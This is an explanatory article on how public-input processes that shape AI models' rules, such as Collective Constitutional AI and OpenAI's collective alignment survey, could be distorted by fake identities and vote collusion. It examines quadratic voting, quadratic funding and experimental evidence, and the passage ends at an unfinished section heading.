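# Collusion and fake identities in public input on AI behavior

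## How AI developers ask the public for rules, and how the answers can be rigged

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide late in training how the models should behave, including which requests to refuse, how to handle political questions, and when to admit doubt. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers they preferred. Some developers also write the rules down. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a list of principles. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave.

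Employees of the two companies write these documents, but since 2023 both companies have also tried asking outsiders. A public-input process is any procedure that collects outsiders' views on how a developer's AI models should behave. As in elections and online polls, one person may vote many times under invented names, and real people may sell or trade their votes. Every known safeguard has drawbacks, often making the process less open or less equal, and researchers disagree about which drawbacks are worth accepting.

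### From public votes to a trained model

In 2023, Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology. The project collected public votes and used them to train a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input.

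The organizers first had to decide who "the public" was. According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, they considered recruiting through social media ads, op-eds and their own networks, but settled on a representative sample of US adults. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 people to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. The organizers used two multiple-choice questions to select only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people submitted off-topic and sometimes unintelligible statements.

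Participants then went to Polis, an open-source platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The organizers added 21 statements of their own as examples of usable ones. They also changed the platform so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

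Turning those votes into a constitution took a good deal of manual work. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria that the two organizations had set beforehand. It removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. Huang and colleagues then ranked these by "group-aware consensus". Polis had sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, and the score multiplies the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups scores about 0.72, while one with 95% in one group and 70% in the other scores about 0.67. Weaker support in one group can therefore lower a statement's rank even when nearly everyone in the other group agrees with it.

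To set the cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the top-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did not want to risk training on a document of an unfamiliar length. The resulting cut-off was 0.723. The researchers then merged overlapping statements and reworded the rest as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

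During training, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer trains on those choices. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues found that the two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Both were research models, and Claude kept using the constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together.

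### From rankings to proposed changes

OpenAI began by paying others to experiment. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes the work of ten teams, which the company and outside experts picked from nearly 1,000 applicants. One team, Inclusive.AI, gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements, so they could show how strongly they felt. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, so results can be skewed even when no one cheats.

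OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for its own survey, published in August 2025. Roughly a third of them lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where good behavior is a matter of opinion, with four candidate answers to each prompt. The researchers generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic views and took the fourth from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers, gave their reasons, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec or vote on rules, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

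To find where the participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model and had it rank the same four answers by the Spec's principles. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into draft changes in two ways. In one, a model read the rankings and reasons, proposed new wording for the Spec, and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported each draft. OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some.

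On Polis, anyone who got in could propose a rule and vote for it. In OpenAI's survey, the company chose the prompts, so an attacker would have had to shift the rankings on whichever prompts were relevant to the rule they were targeting. The automated route looks like the easier of the two to manipulate, since it favors the wording that best fits the rankings, no matter who supplied them.

### What developers and researchers have tried since

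Both of these processes used recruited participants, but the largest exercise since then was open to a much wider group. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked about their hopes and fears, but they did not vote on any rules. Anthropic then surveyed 51,993 Americans recruited from the panel of the polling firm YouGov, again without setting any rules. Anthropic (2026) reported that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

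OpenAI takes input on the Model Spec through feedback forms and public criticism. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists these, along with collective alignment, as sources of past changes, but staff from across the company give final approval. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) likewise wrote *Claude's Constitution* inside Anthropic, and they thank colleagues and external reviewers for their feedback. OpenAI last revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, when it reorganized the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

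*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both fields, concludes that major developers have explored democratic control of alignment but have not meaningfully adopted it. That seems right, so someone who rigged one of these processes today would gain little. The potential gain grows as developers give these processes more authority, which several recent proposals would do.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective decisions at every stage of development, including whether to build a system at all, what data to use and what objectives to train it on. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies the idea of random selection to the people whose ratings train a model, so that they resemble US adults, and evaluates the results against the public constitution of 2023. Beltoft,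 Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose that citizens suggest and contest the rules of a national AI model for as long as it is in use, and that a committee of developers and citizens decide.

### Identity attacks, collusion and campaigning

In an identity attack, which computer scientists call a sybil attack, one person takes part under many identities. In collusion, separate real people coordinate, trade or sell their votes to gain influence that the process was not designed to give them.

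Suppose a disability-rights group emails its members about a public-input process, and 200 of them sign up and vote for a rule on accessibility because they want that rule. This is honest campaigning, not collusion or an identity attack, and punishing it would mean punishing people for caring about the issue. If the group's secretary instead registers 200 members who do not exist, that is an identity attack. If 200 real members take ten dollars each to vote as they are told, or back a trade association's rule on copyright in return for its members' votes on accessibility, that is collusion.

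The line between campaigning and collusion is blurry. For example, a group might email its members a list of recommended votes, which some copy without reading the statements they are voting on. Each is a real person who casts one vote and isn't paid for it. Whether they have done anything wrong depends on whether the organizers of the public input process wanted a vote to be a person's own judgment of the statement or any choice the person freely makes, including following a group they trust.

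A small number of fake accounts can reverse a close vote. If 1,000 people vote on a rule and it passes by 520 to 480, an opponent can defeat it by 521 to 520 by adding 41 fake accounts that vote no. Those accounts make up under 4% of the 1,041 now voting, and no real participant has changed their vote. In general, an attacker needs one more fake identity than the margin.

Vote buyers need only about half as many people, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 21 of the yes voters switch sides for money, the rule fails by 501 to 499. A campaign that honestly brings in 41 new opponents produces the same 521 to 520 result as the invented ones. Nobody could tell the fraud from the campaign by the totals alone, so any defense needs other information, such as who the voters are or how they came to take part.

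An attacker needs far more fake accounts to rig a process that recruits its participants than one that anyone can join. In an open process with no identity check, the attacker signs up 41 times. If the organizers draw their 1,041 voters at random from a survey panel of 100,000, the attacker needs about 3,900 accounts on the panel to expect 41 in the sample. But the organizers then depend on how well the survey company knows its members. The screening questions in Collective Constitutional AI do not help with this, because they tested whether people had heard of generative AI, and someone with ten accounts could have answered them correctly ten times.

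### What an attacker may want

The 41 accounts in the example were meant to block a rule. An attacker may also want to add a rule or discredit the whole process, and the resources needed can differ widely between these aims.

The selection rule in Collective Constitutional AI shows how requiring broad agreement can make it hard for fake accounts to add a principle but very easy for them to remove one near the cut-off. The 38,252 votes average about 139 for each of the 275 statements that survived moderation, because most of the 1,002 participants saw only a fraction of the statements. Suppose a statement has 70 votes from each of the two opinion groups, with 60 in favor in each. It scores 0.735, just above the cut-off of 0.723. Two hostile accounts in one group would lower the score to 0.714 and exclude the statement. By contrast, an attacker would need 164 friendly accounts in each group,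 or 328 in total, to get a statement with only 50% support in each group past the cut-off. These figures assume that the groups and the cut-off stay the same, but a large attack could change both.

Other features of that process hindered attackers, though the organizers had introduced them for different reasons. Moderators could remove a hateful statement no matter how many votes it had. They also merged duplicates, so submitting the same idea fifty times gained nothing. The 30-vote minimum added work for each account used to propose a statement.

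Attackers don't need a majority to discredit a process. If people learn that an unknown number of participants were fake, a developer who dislikes the result has a reason to ignore it, and people who lost the vote have a reason not to accept it. Attackers can also overload the organizers with work. Beltoft and colleagues simulated this tactic, which they call "dilution", alongside "capture", the attempt to get harmful rules adopted. In their model, 1,000 citizens propose and contest rules, and a committee of 50, half developers and half randomly drawn citizens, decides. They counted a run as a success if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless, and asked how many bad actors the process could withstand before more than 5% of runs failed.

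The answer was 55% of the citizens under capture and 80% under dilution. But averaged over all levels of attack, dilution left more items waiting for review, 2,737 compared with 444 under capture. Fewer of the harmless proposals also made it into the document, 40% under dilution compared with 67% under capture.

These thresholds should not reassure anyone much. The simulation assumes that no developer on the committee acts in bad faith. With developers in a quarter of the seats or none, and at least three-quarters of the citizens hostile, the typical run ended with no harmless rules at all. In an open process, a hostile "citizen" may also be just an account, not a separate person. If 1,000 honest people take part, a little over 1,220 hostile accounts would make up 55% of the total, and one person may be able to open that many, whereas it is hard to imagine 55% of a country's people conspiring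 to corrupt a chatbot's rules.

### Four answers

One answer is to verify that every participant is a single real person and then use quadratic voting, where casting v votes on an option uses v squared credits, so that people can show how much they care. Others expect real people to coordinate even when their identities are verified, so they would give less weight to support from people who act together and more to support from people who usually disagree. A third group would give more weight to experts, or to answers that show better judgment, because they think counting heads is a poor way to settle difficult questions. A final group would choose participants by lot, so that nobody can get in by volunteering. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) takes this furthest, proposing a citizens' assembly for all of humanity that is independent of AI companies and national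 governments.

They disagree about whether invented people or coordinated real ones are the greater danger, and whether everyone's view should count equally. They also disagree about whether anyone who wants to join must be allowed to, and whom to trust with the checking, weighting or drawing of lots.

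## The case for quadratic voting among verified people

Suppose 1,000 people vote on 25 proposed rules for a chatbot, and 200 of them are disabled users who care only about the rule on accessibility. The other 800 mildly oppose that rule because it would make answers longer. Under one person, one vote, the rule fails 800 to 200, even if it would help the 200 far more than it would annoy everyone else.

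Economist Glen Weyl, statistician Steven Lalley, legal scholar Eric Posner, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have all worked on ways to make collective decisions reflect how much people care. Quadratic voting gives each participant a limited budget of credits, and each additional vote on the same rule requires more credits than the last. If a participant has 100 credits, one vote on a rule uses 1, two votes use 4, and ten votes use all 100. Asking participants to rate their feelings from 1 to 10 would not work, because anyone who wanted to win would answer 10.

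If the 800 opponents spread their credits evenly over the 25 rules, each spends 4 credits on the accessibility rule and casts two votes against it, for a total of 1,600. If the 200 supporters spend all their credits on the rule, each casts ten votes, for a total of 2,000. The rule passes, but its supporters have no say over the other 24. With these numbers, a minority of just over a sixth can win if it spends all its credits on one rule, but it still loses if it spreads them as evenly as the majority does.

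Majority voting can lose a good deal of value because it ignores how strongly people feel. Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, calculated the loss for a large group choosing between two options when neither is the favorite in advance. If people's stakes follow a normal distribution, majority voting achieves about 80% of the improvement over a coin flip that the group would get by always picking the option with the greater total value.

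### Why the price is squared

In the original version of quadratic voting, people buy votes with money. Suppose a voter gains u dollars' worth of satisfaction if a rule passes and loses the same amount if it fails, so the difference between winning and losing is 2u. If one more vote has probability p of changing the result, that vote is worth 2pu to her. She pays v² dollars for v votes, so the marginal cost is 2v per vote. She buys votes until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit, when 2v = 2pu, or v = pu.

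If p is the same for everyone, people therefore buy votes in proportion to how much they care. With p at 0.1, someone with a $30 stake buys three votes for $9, and someone with a $10 stake buys one vote for $1. Three people with $10 stakes on the other side would cancel out the first voter, as they should, because their stakes also add up to $30. The side with the larger total stake wins, and the organizers don't need to know anyone's stake.

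Prices that aren't quadratic distort the result. If the price rose with the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared four times as much as her neighbor would buy only twice as many votes. If every vote cost the same, people with small stakes would buy none, and the few with the largest stakes would decide the outcome. Lalley and Weyl (2014) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price makes votes proportional to values, because no other price has a marginal cost that rises in a straight line.

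### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The argument so far assumes that every voter has the same chance of changing the result, which is not quite true. Lalley and Weyl worked out what self-interested voters would do without this assumption. In their model, N people choose between two options. Each person's stake is drawn independently from the same bounded distribution. Everyone knows the distribution, but each person knows only her own stake. She decides alone how many votes to buy and pays for them in money. The model also assumes that the outcome shifts gradually around a tie.

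They measured inefficiency on a scale from 0, where the group always picks the option with the greater total value, to 1, where it never does. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only her own votes. In every equilibrium where people with the same stake vote the same way, inefficiency approaches 0 as N grows.

When the two sides are balanced on average, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes. The number they buy shrinks with the fourth root of the population, so in a population 10,000 times as large, each person buys a tenth as many.

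When one side has the advantage, most people buy so few votes that an opponent with an extreme stake could afford to overturn the result alone. The efficiency result still holds because such a person is rarely present, and the probability of there being one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. Goeree and Zhang report that Weyl put the efficiency loss for smaller groups at no more than 4%.

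These assumptions limit what the organizers of a public-input process can conclude from the proof. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a paper on voting in blockchain organizations, stresses that each person must control exactly one account, since someone who divides the same money among n accounts gets √n times as many votes. Voters must also have private values, meaning that each knows what an option is worth to her and would not change her mind if she learned what the others know. This is plausible for a rule about how formal a chatbot should sound, but much less so for a rule about which chemistry questions a model should refuse, because few participants know what such a rule would prevent.

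### Paying with money and spending credits

A developer is unlikely to sell votes on its model's behavior. If people bought votes with money, a rich person's mild preference could outweigh a poor person's urgent need, because the rule measures value by what people will pay. Liang (2021), in *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, notes that Posner and Weyl recommend equal budgets of free credits for the short and medium term. Liang adds that credits limit a determined minority's influence, since its members cannot spend more than their allotment.

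However, Lalley and Weyl's proof does not cover credits. Money has other uses, so a voter who buys extra votes gives up something she values. Free credits are worth nothing outside the process, so in a vote on a single question everyone would spend them all. Credits show how much people care only when voters must divide them among several questions.

Casella and Sanchez write in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that no theory describes how voters would behave in equilibrium when they spread credits over several questions. They do give a simple model, suggested by Weyl, in which a voter believes that an extra vote would have the same effect on any question. Her best strategy is then to cast votes in proportion to her stakes. Someone with 100 credits who cares about two rules in the ratio 3 to 4 would cast six votes on one, using 36 credits, and eight on the other, using 64.

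Credits measure only a person's relative priorities, though. A person whose livelihood depends on both rules and a person who barely cares about either would cast the same six and eight votes if they cared about the two rules in the same proportion. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the organizers want. A fixed budget prevents people from gaining influence by claiming to feel strongly about everything, and many people would consider equal budgets fairer than measuring value in dollars. But the side that values the outcome more in total can lose if its members care a lot about many rules at once.

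### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) propose that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that n donors give. If nine people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 9 and the project receives $81. The donors supply $9 of this, and a shared matching pool adds the other $72. If one person gives $9, the square root is 3 and the project receives $9, with nothing from the pool.

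The formula is meant to correct a problem with public goods, such as free software. Donors weigh the cost of giving against only their own benefit, so projects that help many people a little tend to get too little money. Under quadratic funding, if one of the nine donors gives an extra cent, the project's total rises by about nine cents. She therefore keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth only a ninth of a dollar to her. When all nine donors reach that point, the project has the right amount of funding, because another dollar would be worth one dollar to the group.

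Buterin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of donors, as long as the donors ignore the cost of filling the pool. They also propose paying only a fraction of the full match, since real pools are limited. If the pool paid a tenth of the match, the nine donors' project would receive $16.20.

The number of votes a rule gets under quadratic voting is the square root of the funding it would get from the same credits under quadratic funding. If nine people spend one credit each, the rule gets nine votes, and the funding formula would give it 81 credits. If one person spends nine credits, it gets three votes, and the formula would give it nine credits. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) uses this relationship to show that changes to the funding formula can also apply to voting. Evidence from funding rounds, where people can gain money by cheating, is therefore relevant to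 votes about AI.

### Why the voters must be verified

Both rules favor support from many people over support from a few, so both depend on an accurate count of people. Buterin and colleagues assume that organizers can tell participants apart. They consider one person posing as many a simpler problem than collusion, but a more devastating one. They say quadratic funding cannot get started unless organizers can control it. Their main remedy is effective identity verification, backed by audits of small groups that receive large sums and heavy fines for fraud.

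Quadratic voting with credits can make each fake account more powerful than it is under one person, one vote. Suppose 1,000 honest participants support a rule by 520 to 480. Under one person, one vote, an attacker needs 41 fake accounts to defeat it. Now suppose the rule is one of 25 and each participant spreads 100 credits evenly across them, and so casts two votes on each. The rule then leads by 1,040 votes to 960. An attacker who cares only about this rule can spend all of a fake account's credits on it and cast ten votes, so nine fake accounts are enough to reverse the result.

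The feature that lets 200 disabled users protect something important to them would also let nine fake users do a lot of damage. A developer that used quadratic voting without checking identities could therefore be worse off than one that gave each user one vote.

Verified people could still collude, but Buterin and colleagues argue that self-interest gives them a reason to cheat each other. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, and the pool pays a tenth of the full match. The project receives about $1 million, and each member takes home about $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and lowers her own share by only about $200. If enough members do the same, the scheme collapses.

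A similar argument applies to a vote with credits if the ballot is secret, because a member could promise her votes to the group and then spend her credits on the rules she cares about. The argument is weaker when a scheme's organizers can see what members do and punish them. Weyl has also argued that collusion does little harm in large electorates, but Buterin and colleagues call it perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding.

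### Testing the rule on real people

Even if every voter is real and independent, quadratic voting works only if people use it roughly as the theory predicts. Goeree and Zhang tested this with 250 people in Zurich, in ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. In each round, a computer assigned every member one of two options to favor and a stake of either 10 points (with a probability of 75%) or 70 points. Members bought up to ten votes at a quadratic price and received a rebate equal to the average the others had paid. The points were worth real money.

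Each group used both majority voting and quadratic voting for 20 rounds. The members then chose one method for another 20 rounds. Eighteen of the twenty larger groups chose quadratic voting, compared with four of the ten groups of three.

Groups that chose quadratic voting achieved 93% of the possible benefit with three members, and 85% to 89% with eleven, depending on the price of votes. Majority voting without any mistakes would have achieved about 79% with three members and 71% with eleven. Because these groups chose the rule themselves, they might have been unusually good at using it. But quadratic voting also did better in the first 20 rounds, when every group used both rules.

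Most of the advantage came from rounds in which a few members with a lot at stake faced a larger number with little at stake. Majority voting always gets such cases wrong, while quadratic voting got most of them right. It would have done better if people had followed the theory more closely. In groups of three, members with high stakes should have cast five times as many votes as those with low stakes. The actual ratio was smaller, with averages of 4.4 and 1.6 votes, mainly because members with low stakes bought too many.

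Members with low stakes earned more under quadratic voting in groups of both sizes, partly because they received rebates when others bought votes. In groups of eleven, members with high stakes won more often but spent so much on votes that they earned no more than they would have under majority voting, and less when votes were expensive. In a public-input process with free credits, people who lost to an intense minority would get no such rebate.

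In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. Participants first voted on each proposition, then divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered to them. About half then used quadratic voting, while the rest used a system that gave each person one bonus vote. The researchers kept 313 participants in the quadratic voting group after removing incomplete or careless responses.

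For simplicity, the researchers replaced the square roots with a choice of four ballots. A participant could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2. These weights are close to what someone would get by dividing four credits evenly among four, three, two or one propositions. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, they promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposition that passed.

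Quadratic voting produced the same result as majority voting on all four propositions. It came closest to changing the outcome on immigration, where the proposition failed 124.6 to 124.4, compared with 136 to 130 under majority voting. It had little room to improve on majority voting, because in this group the majority picked the side with more points every time.

To see what might happen in other samples, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections by drawing repeatedly from their participants. A minority won at least one proposition in about 30% of the simulations. Quadratic voting achieved 98% of the possible benefit on average, compared with 94% for majority voting, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they used participants' actual votes, quadratic voting reduced the total benefit in 36% of the simulations in which a minority won.

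One reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent chose the single heavy vote, but under the theory it was the best choice for only 24%, given the points they had assigned. An organizer who hands out credits should therefore expect some participants to put all of them on one rule even when they care about several.

### When some voters know more

Liang examined what happens when voters do not have private values. In his model, taxpayers and officials vote on whether to pay for an audit. The officials know whether they have an opportunity to steal, and when they have one, they buy many votes against the audit. The taxpayers do not know, so they have to buy the same number of votes whether or not the officials can steal.

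Using figures based on road building in Indonesian villages, Liang found an equilibrium in which 2,500 voters almost always approve extra audits when the seven officials have nothing to steal, and almost never approve them when there is something to steal. The officials, a well-informed minority, therefore win when their victory does the most harm. In a simpler version of the model, without audit costs, majority voting always leads to the right choice under the same conditions.

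Liang then ran the audit game online in groups of three, each with one official and two taxpayers. The official could steal in about half of the rounds. An audit took 2 points from each player. Without an audit, an official who could steal gained 6 points and each taxpayer lost 8. Nine groups, or 27 people, finished all 40 rounds. As in the Zurich experiment, they used both voting rules in the first half and then chose one for the second.

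Quadratic voting did much better than the theory predicted. In the first half, which ten groups completed, groups lost an average of 6.21 points per round under quadratic voting, compared with a predicted loss of about 7.26. They lost 6.28 under majority voting, which was not a statistically significant difference from quadratic voting. Officials who could steal faced an audit 54% of the time, about twice as often as predicted, partly because some of them bought few votes against it. In 10 of 101 cases, they voted for the audit.

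Liang suggests altruism or mistakes could explain this, but the data cannot distinguish between them. The same three people played together throughout, so an official may also have been generous in the hope of getting something back later. Strangers in a one-time vote on AI rules would have less reason to hold back, and a company with a lot to lose would have much less. Six of the nine groups chose majority voting for the second half, several of them because it was simpler.

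He also concludes that quadratic voting gives distrusted experts no incentive to reveal what they know, even when they are trustworthy. An example is honest officials who know that an audit would waste everyone's money, when taxpayers would agree if they knew it too. In a vote on AI rules, engineers might buy votes against a safety rule because they know it would not work or because it would cost their employer money, and their votes would not show which reason they had.

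Evidence from actual use is thin. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which bills were most important to fund. Liang, citing a report in Wired, says they found it gave a better signal than the method they had used the year before. But a caucus has a fixed list of members, so it avoids the problem of fake voters.

### Inclusive.AI's votes on model behavior

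Inclusive.AI, one of the teams that OpenAI funded, tried quadratic voting on questions about AI. In one set of experiments, reported in *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues asked people with disabilities and people from the Global South how an image generator should respond to prompts such as "CEO" and "nurse", which can produce stereotypes. Different voting rules led to different winning options. Participants rated the process as most democratic when it used quadratic voting and gave everyone the same number of voting tokens.

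*Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, describes a study of political content with 114 US adults who used generative AI. Each participant received $30. They saw how GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, then discussed the result with a chatbot and afterward with one another. They had 48 hours to vote on four options for future models: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyze the speakers' emotions.

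The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the vote. Two used quadratic voting, in which 4 tokens bought 2 votes, and two used weighted voting, in which each token counted as one vote. Under each rule, one group's members all held the same number of tokens, while in the other group 20% of the participants held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. Participants did not know which version they were in.

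| Average share of a participant's tokens | Quadratic, equal (29 people) | Quadratic, 20/80 (30 people) | Weighted, equal (27 people) | Weighted, 20/80 (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 8.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 14.0% |
| More specific facts | 43.0% | 32.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| User feedback | 15.2% | 21.9% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Speakers' emotions | 26.0% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
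| Average rating of the vote (out of 5) | 3.89 | 4.17 | 3.96 | 3.93 |

The shares add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some participants left tokens unspent. They are also averages across people, not vote totals, so someone with many tokens counts no more than someone with few. The shares therefore cannot show whether large token holders changed the result, although Sharma and colleagues conclude that these holders influenced it.

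All four groups ranked the options in the same order: facts, emotions, feedback and the current model. The largest gap between groups was on facts, where the two quadratic groups differed by about 10 percentage points. Those two groups had only 29 and 30 people, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The study's groups ranged from 26 to 30 people, enough to detect only large differences between voting rules.

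The ratings came from questions such as whether the method was fair and whether it gave participants a meaningful voice. People were fairly satisfied with every version, and quadratic voting with unequal tokens had the highest average rating. Sharma and colleagues also found that quadratic voting and equal tokens each increased participants' trust in the process (p = 0.013 and p = 0.038). But they asked nine questions about the vote and measured ten aspects of democracy, so one or two such results could be due to chance. The evidence that people saw equal tokens as politically more equal is stronger (p < 0.001), but it concerns how power was distributed, not quadratic voting.

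Sharma and colleagues also say that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment could not have shown this, because no group in it used one person, one vote.

Neither this study nor the experiments by Goeree and Zhang, Casella and Sanchez, or Liang introduced fake identities or organized participants to collude. Goeree and Zhang varied the size of the groups and the price of votes. Casella and Sanchez compared voting rules, Liang gave one member better information, and Sharma and colleagues varied the voting rule and the distribution of tokens. Their results are therefore evidence of how separate, real people use quadratic voting, but not of how many fake accounts it can withstand or how easily someone could buy its voters. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants several accounts, or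 let them pay one another for votes, and compare the results with those of groups that could do neither.

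## The case that coordination among real people is the deeper weakness

Even if an organizer checked identities perfectly, so that every account in a public-input process belonged to a different living person, quadratic voting would still reward some of those people for acting together. Each extra vote from the same person costs more than the last, so anyone who can get others to vote for her cause gains their first few votes, which are the cheapest. An identity check can show that two accounts have different owners, but not that the owners decided independently.

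Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, call collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting, whether or not voters have a fixed budget. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, considers a version in which everyone gets the same number of free points, and treats collusion as a bigger worry than bribery or agenda control. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) concluded that proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a real person with no other account, cannot be separated from resistance to collusion.

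### What voters gain by trading

Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. Ana cares only about a rule on accessibility, and Ben cares only about a rule on copyright. If each spends all their credits on the rule they care about, each rule gets ten votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both rules, each of them casts about 7.07 votes for each rule. Each rule then gets about 14.1 votes, 41% more than before, for the same 200 credits in total.

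With a budget of T credits, a voter alone gets √T votes for her cause. A pair who trade get

2 × √(T/2) = √2 × √T

for each cause. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, show that an even split is the best such a pair can do. They were studying Optimism, a blockchain project that asks a selected group of voters to reward useful work after the fact. Their model gives every voter the same number of free tokens and lets nobody spread tokens over several accounts, so the gain of 41% remains even when fake identities are impossible.

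Larger groups gain more. If M voters with M different causes each spend T/M credits on every cause, each cause gets M × √(T/M) votes, which is √M times what its supporter could have cast alone. Four people double their votes, and 25 people get five times as many. *Concave is the New Linear* calculates that someone who divides her credits among M fake accounts also multiplies her votes by √M, so a group of 25 real people can gain her as many votes as 25 fake accounts.

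Ana and Ben gain by swapping because of the square root. Under a linear rule, where twice the credits always give twice the votes, they would gain nothing. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by Tamai and Kasahara that found quadratic voting less resistant to collusion than linear voting. It also describes a variant that takes the square root of a voter's whole budget, then lets her divide the resulting votes. Everyone with 100 credits would have ten votes, and swapping five for five would achieve nothing. But each vote would use the same share of the budget, so a voter would no longer have a reason to divide her votes in proportion to how much she cares.

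People can also trade votes under one person, one vote. If each rule has its own ballot, Ana can support Ben's rule in return for his support on hers, as legislators often do. But nobody can put more than one vote on a rule, so a bloc needs a majority of those voting to pass a rule, however well it is organized.

Quadratic voting lets a much smaller bloc win. Suppose 1,000 people vote on 25 rules, and three groups of 100 each care about only one rule, which is different for each group. The other 700 people mildly oppose all three rules and spread their credits evenly over the 25, so each person casts two votes against each of the three, for a total of 1,400 per rule. A group acting alone casts 1,000 votes for its own rule and loses. If the three groups trade votes, each member spends a third of her credits on each of the three rules, which gives her about 5.8 votes per rule. The bloc then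 casts 1,732 votes for each rule and wins all three. Under one person, one vote, it would lose each by 700 to 300.

A briber also has to pay fewer people than under one person, one vote. In the earlier example, where a rule leads by 1,040 votes to 960, paying a supporter to put all her credits against the rule removes two votes for it and adds ten against it. Seven such bribes reverse the result, to 1,026 against 1,030, while one person, one vote would require 21.

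### Deals that leave nobody worse off

Ana and Ben's trade was easy to arrange because each cared about only one rule. Georgescu and colleagues looked for trades among people with more varied interests. Their strict standard required that the total vote on every option stay the same, that no member spend more credits than before, and that at least one member spend fewer.

One method is to exchange votes. Suppose one member plans to cast six votes on rule A and two on rule B, while another plans the reverse. Each would spend 40 credits. If each moves one vote to the rule she cares less about, each casts five and three and spends 34 credits. Each rule still gets eight votes, but each member has six more credits to use elsewhere.

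Opponents can also make deals. If one member plans to cast seven votes for a rule and another plans nine against it, the net result is two votes against. They can get the same result if the first casts none and the second casts two, which saves the first 49 credits and the second 77. People outside the deal lose nothing on that rule, but the pair now has 126 more credits to spend on other rules.

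According to Georgescu and colleagues, almost any practical vote will create opportunities for exchanges of this kind, because people's preferences never line up perfectly. That doesn't show how many people would take them. Members would have to find one another, reveal what they want and trust one another to follow through. Saved credits are also useful only if there is another rule to spend them on.

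### Why a partner might cheat

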